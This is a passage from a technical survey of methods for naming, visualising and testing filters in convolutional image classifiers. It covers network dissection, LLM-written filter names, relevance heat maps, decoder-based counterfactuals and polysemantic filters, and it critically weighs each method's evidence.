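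The classification result has a similar weakness. Balanced accuracy does not reflect how rare airplanes are, and only 2 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes show them. If the rule is wrong equally often on airplanes and on other pictures, it would wrongly flag about 144 pictures in a random sample of 1,000 that contains two airplanes. A high activation in filter 150 makes an airplane much more likely, but most pictures above the threshold would still show something else.

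### What the 4% cut-off implies

The same IoU can describe very different filters, depending on the size of the concept. A filter's active area covers 1% of the total area. If a concept also covers 1%, an IoU of 4% means that less than 8% of the active area is on the concept. If the concept covers 25%, the same IoU means that all of the active area is on it. A concept that covers more than 25% or less than 0.04% of the total area cannot pass the 4% cut-off, however well the filter matches it. A filter for sky or for door handles could therefore fail to get the right name because of the concept's size.

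The reference areas also contain errors. The segmentation model reaches a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects and 28.8% on parts, so a filter that located an object perfectly would typically score far below 100% against those areas. On the project's website, Bau, Zhou and colleagues show 30 selected filters from three networks as good examples, with scores from 5.8% to 29.3%.

The cut-off is still well above the IoU expected if a filter's active area had no relation to a concept, which is at most 1%. But the method picks the best of more than a thousand concepts, which makes a lucky match more likely. In 2017, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random mixtures of those filters and ran the same search with the same 4% cut-off. The mixtures matched 80% fewer different concepts than the original filters. So most of the concepts that single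 filters match are not an artefact of the search, but passing the cut-off does not prove a good match, since some of the random mixtures passed it too.

Human raters also judged the labels. They looked at 15 images per filter, with the most active areas highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of them. For 194 of the 256 filters, they accepted a description that a person had written for an earlier study. Among these filters, raters accepted 71% of the labels from network dissection, while a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has few suitable words for simple patterns. The same problem appears in a middle layer, where network dissection chose "crosswalk" for a filter that a person had described as "horizontal lines".

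The exact cut-off seems to matter little for comparing networks, because changing it alters the number of labelled filters but not the ranking of the networks. Anyone relying on the name of a single filter should look at its IoU and at the images.

### Naming filters after classes

*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks by Tagging Filters* (Nguyen, Weller and colleagues, 2021) presents Filtag, a method that needs only the photographs' class labels, whereas network dissection needs concepts outlined in the images. Filtag scales the activations in each layer to between 0 and 1, averages each feature map, and then averages the results over all photographs of a class. It tags the filters in a layer that have the highest averages for a class with that class's name. The user decides whether to tag a fixed number of filters per class, *k*, or a fixed share, *q*.

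With *k* = 1, one filter in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 got the tags "goldfinch", "toucan" and "European fire salamander". Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it detects a black and yellow pattern. Another filter, with the tags "table lamp", "yurt" and "lampshade", seems to respond to trapezoids. In both cases, a person has to infer the concept from the tags.

Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 100 filters by hand and found that the tags had something in common for 88 of them. This count may be too high, because people are good at finding similarities. A yurt and a lampshade might seem unrelated to someone who wasn't looking for a shared shape. Reviewers who did not know which sets of tags were real and which were random could have given a better estimate.

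In a second test, Nguyen and colleagues checked whether a picture's correct class was among the 50 most frequent tags on its most active filters. With *q* at 25%, this was true for 80% of the pictures. But at that setting each of the 1,000 classes becomes a tag on a quarter of the filters, so an average filter has 250 tags, too many to serve as a description. They acknowledge this trade-off.

Filtag's main limit is that it labels filters only with class names, so it cannot name ears, wings or legs. A filter tagged "goldfinch" may also well lower the "goldfinch" logit, but readers can easily mistake the tag for a description of the filter's effect.

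### Scoring a filter against a list of concepts

*ConceptFlow* also uses a fixed list, but its list includes parts and simple shapes as well as classes. It studies two small networks. One sorts handwritten digits into odd and even with 99.6% accuracy, and the other sorts animals into carnivores and herbivores with 83.9% accuracy. The digit list has 21 concepts, from "vertical stroke" to "digit 7", and the animal list has 49.

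To describe a filter, ConceptFlow first generates a "learning image", a picture of the pattern the filter has learned. It blends this image with an ordinary photograph to emphasise the pattern, then runs the blend through the network. An attention module divides the resulting feature map into patches and compares each patch with a list of learned vectors, one per concept. A softmax converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1, and the average of these shares over all patches is the filter's concept profile for that photograph.

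Since the shares must add up to 1, some concepts always get a high share, even if none of them fits. The profile also depends on the photograph and on all the filters that process the blend, not only on the filter in question. ConceptFlow links seals to "quadrupedal", among other concepts, and suggests that this is because seals have four limbs and often hold their bodies like four-legged animals. That may be right, but the list contained no better word for a seal's posture.

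ConceptFlow then looks for links between concepts in neighbouring layers. If the share of "cornered shape" in one filter rises and falls with the share of "digit 7" in a filter of the next layer, ConceptFlow treats their connection as a conceptual pathway. In the digit network, cutting these pathways reduced accuracy to about 50%, the level of guessing, by the time nearly 30% of connections were gone. Removing nearly 95% of the other connections left accuracy at around 60%. In the animal network, cutting the pathways reduced accuracy to as low as 40%, below the roughly 60% expected from guessing.

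These results show that the method finds important connections, but they aren't evidence that the names are correct. Filters whose outputs vary together may have important connections whatever their names. Repeating the experiment with the concept names shuffled between filters would show whether the names contribute anything. The method also trains the attention module together with the classifier, so it does not apply directly to an already trained network.

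### Letting a language model write the names

A language model doesn't need a list. Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025), in *LLEXICORP*, use GPT-4o, a model that accepts both pictures and text, to explain single predictions of VGG-16 in four stages:

1. **Selection.** Concept relevance propagation, a method that traces a class's score backwards through the network, picks the five most relevant filters and marks where in the photograph each one matters.
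2. **Naming.** GPT-4o receives example images for each filter, with the important areas highlighted, and describes the pattern they share.
3. **Context.** GPT-4o receives the original photograph, the highlighted area and the description. It decides how the two are related, and what the pattern has to do with the predicted class.
4. **Summary.** GPT-4o combines the five explanations into one paragraph, without seeing any pictures again.

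VGG-16 classified a photograph of a lizard as an American chameleon. The most relevant filter was named "lizards", and the third most relevant was named "elongated green leaves or stems". The fifth was named "circular holes or openings", which GPT-4o matched to the lizard's eye.

The third stage can produce a convincing explanation for a bad name. One filter was named "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns", but its highlighted area in a photograph of a cheeseburger contained French fries. GPT-4o's explanation was that the fries have a similar shape and that restaurants often serve them with cheeseburgers. The filter may respond to parallel rods of any material, in which case "wooden" was a naming mistake that the explanation should have corrected instead of justifying. The instructions allow GPT-4o to report that a pattern is absent, but they also allow matches based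 on a shared shape or on things that often appear together, and almost any name can meet one of these conditions.

Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to judge the explanations of eight photographs. Over all filters, the volunteers agreed in 78% of answers that the name described a common pattern in the example images, and in 61% that it described the highlighted area in the photograph. For the most relevant filter, the figures were 94% and 85%. For each of the other four, agreement about the highlighted area was between 52% and 58%. The volunteers rated the summary as more helpful than the separate explanations in only a third of answers. The survey measures whether the text fits the pictures, not whether the network used the pattern in the way the text describes.

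### Searching for a better name

LLEXICORP writes each name once and never checks it against the filter. LINE, from Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, tries one name after another and keeps the one that activates the filter most. It starts with the 1,000 class names of ImageNet, measures the filter's average activation on 50 photographs of each class, and puts the five best names and five random ones on a scoreboard. Then it repeats a cycle, normally ten times:

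1. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept of one to three words.
2. An image generator makes five realistic pictures of the concept, from different angles and in different light.
3. The classifier processes these pictures, and the filter's average activation becomes the concept's score.
4. The concept and its score go on the scoreboard.

Finally, the language model tries to summarise the three best concepts in a more general one. LINE scores this summary the same way and returns the concept with the highest score overall. LINE needs only the filter's activations, not the network's weights or gradients.

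Zaigrajew and colleagues publish the full record for one filter of a ResNet-50 that classifies scenes. Some of the entries are:

| Concept | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pool table | Starting list | 0.88 |
| Dumbbell | Starting list | 0.72 |
| Flat surface | Second cycle | 0.11 |
| Weightlifting | Third cycle | 1.46 |
| Weighted axis | Fifth cycle | 0.16 |
| Table-based exercise | Summary | 0.66 |

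The final name, "weightlifting", scores clearly higher than "pool table", the best name on the starting list. But it doesn't explain why pool tables activate the filter more than dumbbells do. After the third cycle, nearly all the proposals were about weights and bars, and the search never returned to pool tables. Zaigrajew and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a filter may respond to several things. The low score of "weighted axis" is hard to interpret, because an image generator may not be able to draw one.

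LINE was compared with older methods on 100 units in each of six networks, four of them convolutional. The main measure, AUC, is the probability that a picture generated from the name activates the unit more strongly than a random real photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. LINE averaged 0.95, while CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.84. CLIP-Dissect picks the best name from a list using CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits a picture.

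This test favours LINE, which chooses names by how strongly generated pictures activate the unit and used the same image generator as the test. With a different generator, LINE's score fell slightly, to 0.93. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore also used real photographs, measuring the correlation between a unit's activations and how well another model judged the name to fit each photograph. LINE was again the best overall, but its average correlation was only about 0.05, compared with 0.04 for the next method. A name that describes a unit's strongest activations well can therefore be a very poor predictor of its activations on ordinary photographs.

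### Fixed and open vocabularies

A fixed vocabulary gives different researchers the same names for the same filter and lets them count and compare concepts across networks. When the vocabulary lacks the right word, the typical error is to choose the nearest one available, as with "crosswalk". Gurkan, Arica and Yarman Vural (2025) had this problem with a list of 200 objects that did not include "reptile". For a photograph of an alligator lizard, their method listed objects that are often white.

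Gurkan and colleagues also found that network dissection assigned only 24 to 29 of the same 200 concepts in the last convolutional layers of two ResNet-18s and two VGG-16s. It labelled 395 to 484 of the 512 filters in each layer, so more than a dozen filters shared each name on average. They attribute this to the high activation threshold, which discards most of a filter's activity, and to the rule of one label per filter. Their alternative method averages a filter's activation over the whole area of each concept, without a threshold, and keeps the 30 highest-ranking concepts for each filter. It assigned at least 199 of the 200 concepts in every network. However, it gives every filter 30 concepts, even a filter that matches none of them, so assigning more concepts does not mean that the names are better.

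Open vocabularies avoid the problem of a word missing from the list, but they add errors from the language model and the image generator. The benefit may also be smaller than it seems. In LINE, a new concept beat the starting list for 25% of units. But when Zaigrajew and colleagues restricted LINE to the starting list of 1,000 class names, its AUC was still 0.90, and its correlation was almost unchanged. How a method chooses between names apparently matters at least as much as how many names it has. INVERT, an older method that chose from the same 1,000 names, had an AUC of 0.82, and CLIP-Dissect had 0.84 with 20,000 common English words.

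With either kind of vocabulary, a naming method can confuse objects that often appear together. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cartons. If many of the images that activate it most strongly show cats in cartons, a naming method may call it "cat". Similarly, a unit for spiderwebs may get the name "spider". To avoid this, the paper's method finds, for each strongly activating image, the most similar image that activates the unit less than average, such as a cat without a carton. A language model then has to name what is present in the first group and absent from the second.

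The same idea works for methods that compare images and names as vectors. If *φ*⁺ is the vector of an activating image and *φ*⁻ that of its counterpart, both of length 1, the corrected vector is

$$v = \phi^+ - \gamma\,\langle \phi^+, \phi^- \rangle\, \phi^-$$

The term in angle brackets measures how much the two vectors have in common. With *γ* = 1, the formula removes everything in the direction of the second image, so most of the cat disappears and most of the carton remains. Smaller values of *γ* remove less, which is safer when the concept looks like whatever usually appears with it.

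It may be better to leave some filters unnamed. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) skip a filter unless its activation on the top 1% of images is at least about ten times its median. For the remaining filters, they test each candidate name by generating pictures of what it describes and counting how many activate the filter as strongly as its top 1% of real images do. For one filter in a ResNet-18, 98% of the pictures of "curly dense coat" met this threshold, but only 26% of the pictures of "small round beards" did, even though both names came from images that strongly activated the filter.

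In a ResNet-50, the names chosen by Ji and colleagues' method had an average success rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect's and 45% for network dissection's. The comparison is not quite fair, because Ji and colleagues discarded names with below-average success rates before calculating the 86%. With those names included, their average is 73%, which is still the highest.

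## Can a filter's effect be shown as a picture?

A filter's effect can be shown as a heat map or a decoded image. A heat map marks the parts of a photograph where the influential filters are active. To make a decoded image, researchers change the filters' activations and have a second network, called a decoder, generate an image from the result. Heat maps show where the evidence for a classification is, but not what it is. Decoded images are easier to interpret, but some of what they show may come from the decoder instead of the classifier.

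### Weighting feature maps by filter effects

A feature map already records where a filter is active. To make a heat map for class *c*, a program multiplies each feature map by a number for the filter's influence on the class, adds up the results at each position, and replaces negative sums with zero:

$$M_c(i,j) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k e_{kc}\,A_{k,ij}\Big)$$

The weight $e_{kc}$ is positive if filter *k* supports the class. The program then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph and rescales its values to run from 0 to 1.

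Methods differ mainly in how they choose the weights. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues used the last layer's own weights, and Grad-CAM uses averaged gradients. In the earlier ski example, the pooled activations of the snow, tree and water filters were 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and their weights for "ski resort" were 1.5, 0.5 and −1.0. With 2×2 feature maps, the calculation might look like this:

```
snow     trees    water     weighted sum

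4 4      0 0      0 0        6  6
0 0      0 4      2 0       -2  2
```

The four sums average 3.0, which is the "ski resort" logit, so the map divides the logit among the positions. After the ReLU and the rescaling, the snow has a brightness of 1 and the trees have a brightness of 0.33.

Using the measured filter effects (3.0, 0.5 and −0.5) as weights instead lowers the trees' brightness to 0.17. A filter's effect already depends on how active the filter is, so multiplying the effect by the feature map counts the activation twice.

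The ReLU also hides the water, which is evidence against the class. Rescaling makes the brightest spot equally bright whether the evidence was strong or weak, so brightness can't be compared between photographs. A bright spot is less precise than it looks, because each activation in a late layer can depend on a large part of the photograph.

### Responsibility, necessity and sufficiency as weights

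CexCNN, which Debbi introduced in 2021, weights each filter by its responsibility. Filters that can replace each other therefore still appear on the map, but a filter's weight doesn't reflect the size of its effect.

SUNY, the method of Xuan and colleagues, draws two maps for each photograph, one for necessity and one for sufficiency. It finds the more necessary filters by removing one filter at a time, and the more sufficient ones by keeping only one at a time. Within each group, it estimates the filters' Shapley values and uses them as weights, giving all other filters a weight of zero. If two filters can fully replace each other, removing either one alone changes little, so both would probably be missing from the necessity map.

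SUNY has two versions. SUNY-filter switches filters off by setting their weights to zero, which may leave a constant output in networks with batch normalisation, such as ResNet-50. SUNY-feature instead changes the photograph by hiding or keeping the area where a filter is active. It therefore measures the importance of that area, which other filters may also respond to.

The necessity and sufficiency maps can highlight different parts of a photograph. For a photograph of a dog sled, the necessity map highlighted the sled and the sufficiency map highlighted the dog. Photographs of two kingfisher species had similar sufficiency maps, centred on the head and neck, but their necessity maps highlighted the bellies, which differ between the species. In one photograph that the classifier assigned to the wrong kingfisher species, the necessity map highlighted a red belly, which is typical of the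 species the classifier chose.

Xuan and colleagues compared the maps with those of older methods. The deletion score is the average probability of the class while a program removes pixels from the photograph, the most important first, so it should be low. The insertion score is the average while the program adds them back, and should be high. A third measure is the share of the map's brightness that falls inside a box around the object. Some of the results for ImageNet are:

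| Method | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, VGG-16 | Share in box, VGG-16 | Share in box, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.110 | 0.611 | 57.7% | 59.8% |
| CexCNN | 0.116 | 0.603 | 65.2% | 57.4% |
| SUNY-filter | 0.102 | 0.639 | 65.6% | 68.6% |
| SUNY-feature | 0.101 | 0.647 | 65.6% | 68.0% |

In tests of three networks on two datasets, CexCNN had worse deletion and insertion scores than Grad-CAM in all six cases, possibly because it ignores the size of effects. The deletion and insertion tests favour SUNY-feature, however, because it chooses its weights in nearly the same way as the tests score a map, by hiding parts of the photograph and recording the probability. The box measure can give a correct map a low score. For example, if a classifier recognises dog sleds by the snow around them, a correct map highlights the snow.

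### One filter's share of one prediction

All these maps add many filters together. Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, introduced, makes a separate map for each filter. It starts with the score of one class and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. If unit *j* has relevance $R_j$, each of its inputs *i* receives a share in proportion to what it contributed:

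$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{m} a_m w_{mj}}\,R_j$$

Here *a* is an activation and *w* is a weight. To isolate one filter, the method sets the relevance of all other filters in its layer to zero before continuing down to the pixels. The resulting map shows the areas through which this filter contributed to this prediction, and its values sum to the size of the contribution.

In the ski example, each filter's relevance matches its ablation effect, but in earlier layers the two can differ. Suppose a later filter outputs ReLU(*a* − *b*), with *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, and has a relevance of 1. The formula gives *a* a relevance of 3, but zeroing *a* lowers the output by only 1. Relevance divides up the score, so checking a filter's effect still requires an intervention.

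Achtibat and colleagues made such a check on a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it. In a VGG-16, several filters that respond to white strokes had high relevance at the watermark. They zeroed the 20 most relevant filters there, one after another, and found that the network had used these filters to help recognise the safe but did not depend on them. One of them, filter 361, also supported other classes whose photographs often have watermarks, such as "whistle" and "can opener". But the network used the same filter for puma whiskers and spiderweb threads, so deleting it to remove the influence of watermarks could harm legitimate predictions.

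Another case shows why a map of activations alone is not enough. Four filters in a VGG-16 were active in partly overlapping places on the buttons of both laptops and remote controls. For "remote control", the two filters for round buttons had positive relevance and the one for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth filter had little relevance for either class but mattered for "typewriter keyboard".

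For a user study, Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a black border around the picture. Participants looked at explanations and judged whether the border had affected the prediction:

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
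| Integrated gradients, another kind of heat map | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. The participants who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, although they did worst. Participants rated concept relevance propagation least clear, perhaps because it involves more material. It comes with example images for each filter, so the study does not show how much of its advantage came from the maps. The participants also knew which flaw to look for, which makes the task easier than finding an unknown one.

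The example images are included because a heat map doesn't identify the pattern. Achtibat and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that estimates people's ages. The heat maps for a child, a young adult and an old person all highlight the eyes. The example images suggest that the classifier used large irises for the child and wrinkles for the old person, but a viewer who saw only the maps would have to guess.

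Numbers attached to the maps can also mislead. Kůr and colleagues used this technique to explain a chameleon photograph, and GPT-4o's summary lists the lizard filter as having 40.62% of the influence. The percentages for the five selected filters add up to 100%, so they are apparently shares of those five filters' combined relevance, not of the whole prediction.

### Choosing which filters to change

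A decoded image can show what would have to be different for the classifier to give another answer, but producing one requires first choosing which filters to change. Tariq, Zia and Ghafoor (2025) trained small additional networks to make this choice in *Towards Counterfactual and Contrastive Explainability and Transparency of DCNN Image Classifiers*, which first appeared in a journal in 2022. Their classifier was a VGG-16 with global average pooling that recognises 200 bird species with 69.5% accuracy.

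Let *g* be the list of the 512 pooled activations for a photograph, and *h* the final part of the classifier, which turns them into a prediction. One additional network produces a mask *m* of zeros and ones, and another produces a list *d* of increases, such that

$$h(g \circ m) = \text{original class} \qquad h(g + d) = \text{target class}$$

The circle means that each activation is multiplied by its entry in the mask. The filters the mask keeps are called "minimum correct", and the filters that need an increase are called "minimum incorrect". Both networks learn to produce the desired class while a penalty keeps the mask or the increases small. Training also rewards the mask network for filters that contribute strongly to the class's logit.

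For a photograph of a red-winged blackbird, 13 filters were enough to keep the prediction at 99.8%. Two of the three most active filters responded to the red spot on the wing. To change the prediction to "bronzed cowbird", the second network increased the activity of filters that respond to a red eye and to a bluish tinge on the wing, among others. Tariq and colleagues tested these descriptions of the filters by editing the photograph. Changing the eye colour alone did not change the prediction. Adding a bluish patch to the wing changed it to "bronzed cowbird" with a probability of 53%, and making both edits raised this to 82%.

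In another case, the classifier mistook a red-winged blackbird for a myrtle warbler. The most active of the kept filters responded to branches in the background, and the spot on the bird's wing was orange instead of red. Changing the spot to red led the classifier to give the correct label, with a probability of 96%. Edits like these are good evidence because they test the named pattern directly on the unaltered network. But there are only two cases, and neither has a control edit, such as a patch of the same size in an irrelevant colour.

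Tariq and colleagues also removed the filters that the masks kept for a whole class. Removing 31 such filters reduced the classifier's accuracy on red-winged blackbirds from 93.3% to 30.0%, and its overall accuracy fell to 67.6%. The results for four other species were similar. Removing random filters did not change the accuracy on red-winged blackbirds, but it lowered the accuracy on myrtle warblers from 53.3% to 40.0%.

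That experiment shows that the filters are necessary for the class. Keeping only a few filters gives much weaker evidence. When Tariq and colleagues trained the mask network to produce "red-winged blackbird", it succeeded on 99.1% of all 5,794 test photographs by keeping 16 filters on average, though only 30 of the photographs show that species. Removing nearly all the filters also removes the evidence for every other species, so the few that remain can produce almost any answer. A small set of filters may therefore preserve a prediction without being the reason for it. The sets also aren't strictly minimal, since quadrupling the penalty nearly halved their average size, from 21.9 filters to 11.4.

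### Drawing the change

Khan, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Counterfactual Visual Explanations (FCVE)*, added a decoder to this method. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the classifier and train the decoder to reconstruct each picture from the classifier's activations in its last convolutional layer, without altering any of them. The training reduces the average absolute difference between the pixels of the original and the reconstruction.
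2. Use the earlier method to find the filters that keep the prediction and those whose increase would change it to the target class.
3. Alter the activations of these filters.
4. Give the altered activations to the decoder and compare its image with the original.

They tried this on two datasets of small greyscale pictures, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothes of Fashion-MNIST. When they shifted the activations of a 7 towards "9", the decoder produced a 9. A T-shirt became a long-sleeved pullover, and trousers became a shirt.

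Khan and colleagues measured how realistic the images were with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more similar. FCVE scored 0.50 on the digits and 2.02 on the clothes, while the best of four older methods scored 22.83 and 62.31. But FCVE's images also differed most from the originals, by an average of 0.098 per pixel for digits and 0.198 for clothes, compared with 0.016 and 0.013 for the method that stayed closest to the originals. FCVE thus produces realistic images of the target class, but it does not show the smallest change needed to reach that class.

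Khan and colleagues call the explanations faithful, meaning that they reflect how the classifier decides, and cite the removal experiments on birds as evidence. Those experiments support the choice of filters for a different dataset, but they did not use a decoder, so they cannot show that the decoded images are faithful. Khan and colleagues do not report whether the classifier assigns the decoded images to the target class.

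The drawings also contain details that the altered activations may not determine. The increases apply to pooled activations, which carry no information about position, so the decoder has to place a new stroke or sleeve where such things usually are. When the T-shirts turned into pullovers, their printed patterns disappeared. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that shape matters more than pattern in telling the two classes apart. But the decoder might lose the patterns even from unaltered activations. Comparing the altered drawing with one decoded from unaltered activations, instead of with the original picture, would separate the two explanations.

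### Comparing the decoder with an ordinary autoencoder

*Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (Schneider and Vlachos, 2022) presents ClaDec, which includes a comparison of this kind. ClaDec also trains a decoder on the activations of a frozen classifier, but it does not alter those activations. It shows the decoded image beside the original and the output of an ordinary autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder has the same design as the classifier and decoder together, but both of its halves are trained only to reconstruct the picture.

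If a detail is missing from the classifier's decoded image but present in the autoencoder's, the classifier has probably discarded it. If it is missing from both, the decoder may be the cause. For handbags from Fashion-MNIST, the autoencoder preserved the grey tones and the classifier's decoder did not, so the classifier apparently doesn't rely on them. Fine textures were missing from both images, so the comparison can't show whether the classifier discarded them. The same could be true of the patterns on FCVE's T-shirts.

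A detail that survives in the reconstruction may still be irrelevant to the classifier. Schneider and Vlachos also attached a decoder to an untrained classifier with random weights and 10% accuracy. The reconstruction error was 5.4, lower than the 6.1 for a fully trained classifier but higher than the ordinary autoencoder's error of about 3.3. A recognisable image therefore shows only that the layer contains enough information to draw the picture.

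There is better evidence that decoded images reflect what a trained classifier has learned. On CIFAR-100, images decoded from the third-last layer of a VGG network differed more from the originals than an autoencoder's images did. Yet a new classifier trained on the decoded images reached 43% accuracy, compared with 37% for one trained on the autoencoder's images. When the images were decoded from the last layer instead, accuracy was 31%, below the 37% for the autoencoder's images.

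Schneider and Vlachos also trained separate decoders for small groups of filters. With about 2% of the filters in the last convolutional layer, some classes remained recognisable, while others became blurred mixtures, such as overlapping trainers and trousers. Since each decoder is trained on the same filters it later uses, it never receives unfamiliar activations. The images show what information the filters contain, but not how the filters affect the prediction.

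In a user study, 59 people, most of whom did not know what deep learning is, compared original pictures of clothes with ClaDec's images and described what the classifier had kept or lost. Schneider and Vlachos judged 98% of the 295 answers to be valid. About two thirds mentioned the overall shape and a quarter mentioned patterns or textures, though the instructions had used some of these words. The researchers left out the autoencoder's images because they were similar to the originals here, and to keep the task simple. The study therefore shows that people can describe differences between two pictures, but not whether they can tell the classifier's omissions from the decoder's errors.

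### Interventions on a compressed code

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, worried that changing a classifier's activations directly could create combinations that no picture would produce. So they inserted autoencoders at several layers. Each autoencoder compresses the activations into a smaller set of maps, called a code, and reconstructs the activations from the code. Training mainly rewarded reconstructions that led to the same final prediction, but also encouraged smooth maps with few active areas.

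They then zeroed each map in the code with a probability of 10% and recorded what happened in the later layers and the output. They used these records to build a causal model in which each layer's code depends on the previous layer's code. A map's effect is the probability of a class when the map is set to a certain value, minus the class's probability without the intervention. To show what a map responds to, they displayed it beside photographs with similar maps.

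In a VGG-16 that detects pedestrians, the largest average effect was 0.175. A map that followed a person's outline had an effect of 0.097, and one that responded to feet had only 0.0007, so visible feet seem to matter little. Harradon and colleagues did not report how well the causal model's predictions match the network's. The model is coarse because it reduces each map to its average and sorts the averages into only two levels. They also did not measure whether the decoder turns an altered code into realistic activations, as they expected. A code with one map set to zero may be unlike any code from the training.

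### The classifier's reasons and the decoder's habits

A decoder can reconstruct every training picture perfectly and still misrepresent an intervention. Suppose one filter responds to loops and another to tails, and every training picture with a loop also has a tail. A decoder could reach zero training error by drawing the loop from the first filter and the tail from the second, or by drawing both from the first. If a researcher increased only the loop filter, a decoder that draws both from that filter would add a tail as well, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the change in the classifier involved tails.

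Keeping the altered activations close to normal ones reduces this risk. *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (2021) describes a method that changes only the features of a picture that would be exceptional for the target class, and gives them values normal for that class. But values that are normal for each filter alone can still form an unusual combination.

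To test the decoder, the researcher can run the decoded image back through the classifier and compare the resulting activations with the altered ones that the decoder received. In the example, the unwanted tail would activate the tail filter, which the researcher had not changed. Checking only the predicted class would miss this, because the classifier would still recognise the image as a 9 if the decoder had drawn a typical one. No decoder is perfect, so the researcher should first measure the same mismatch for unaltered activations. Only a clearly larger mismatch after the intervention would suggest that the decoder has added something that was not in the altered activations.

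A second control applies increases of the same size to randomly chosen filters and selects cases where the classifier's answer stays at 7. If the decoder still draws a convincing 9 in those cases, the 9 comes from the decoder. Training several decoders from different random starting weights would also help, since the activations alone cannot determine any detail that only some of the decoders draw.

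## Why do many filters not match one concept?

A filter can have a large effect on a prediction and still have no accurate short name. Network dissection and similar methods work best when each filter responds to one concept and each concept has its own filter, which is rarely the case in trained classifiers. Some filters respond to several unrelated things, and some concepts activate dozens of filters. A filter may also respond to the absence of something, to things that usually appear together, or to a pattern that people have no word for. Better naming methods can solve only some of these problems.

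### Polysemantic filters and superposition

One filter in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier from 2014, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to activate the filter contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a shared pattern. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) call such a filter polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts.

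If a researcher named this filter "cat face" and then found that removing it lowered accuracy on "sports car", they might conclude that the classifier uses cats to recognise cars.

In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) looked for polysemantic filters in a late layer of Inception-v3. For each filter, they took the 100 images that activated it most and grouped them by the pooled activations of all 2,048 filters in the layer. The images for filter 35 formed two groups, apples and sports. Most of the filters they analysed were polysemantic to some degree.

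The number of groups depends on how similar images must be to be grouped together. Another filter's images formed two groups, scuba divers and other underwater scenes, at one setting and a single group at a looser one. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) therefore calls a filter polysemantic only if its concepts are unrelated. People can still disagree about which concepts are unrelated. For example, the filter for black and yellow patterns has the tags "goldfinch" and "European fire salamander", which share those colors but are different kinds of animal.

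A common explanation for polysemantic filters is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has filters. Suppose a layer has only two filters, with activations *a* and *b*. Cats activate the first, cars activate the second, and snow activates both. The next layer can still tell the three concepts apart:

| In the photograph | *a* | *b* | Cat: ReLU(*a* − *b*) | Car: ReLU(*b* − *a*) | Snow: ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) |
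|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Snow | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both filters are polysemantic, but the network makes a mistake only when a cat and a car appear together. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together. A layer with hundreds of filters can also represent each concept with a different combination of many filters, so any two concepts interfere only slightly.

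*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated polysemantic units in small artificial networks. InceptionV1 has more polysemantic filters in its later layers, possibly because concepts such as floppy ears are less common than simple edges. According to the paper, superposition itself probably occurs in real networks, but it is much less certain that the geometric patterns found in the small networks do too.

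Polysemantic filters alone do not prove superposition. Suppose that, before the ReLU, one filter outputs cat + car and another outputs cat − car. Both respond to both concepts, but half their sum gives exactly "cat" and half their difference gives exactly "car". The two filters represent only two concepts, which do not interfere with each other, so this is not superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways polysemantic units can arise without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, adds that such units also appear in models with spare capacity, and that nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained network.

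### Splitting one filter into two

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, detect polysemantic filters by looking at where their activation comes from. If a filter responds to fur in two breeds of dog, the same filters in the previous layer should activate it in both cases. If it responds to two unrelated concepts, different filters should. The method has three steps:

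1. Find filters that matter to at least two classes. A filter matters to a class if, in more than 75% of the class's training images, it accounts for over 3% of the layer's contribution to the logit. The contribution is the gradient times the activation.
2. For each of the two classes, estimate in the same way how much every filter in the previous layer contributes to this filter's activation, and average over the images. This gives two lists of numbers, $r_1$ and $r_2$.
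3. Compare the lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common:

$$S = \frac{r_1 \cdot r_2}{\lVert r_1\rVert\,\lVert r_2\rVert}$$

A filter counts as polysemantic if its similarity *S* is below 0.5. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, filter 1660 matters to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", and its *S* is 0.47.

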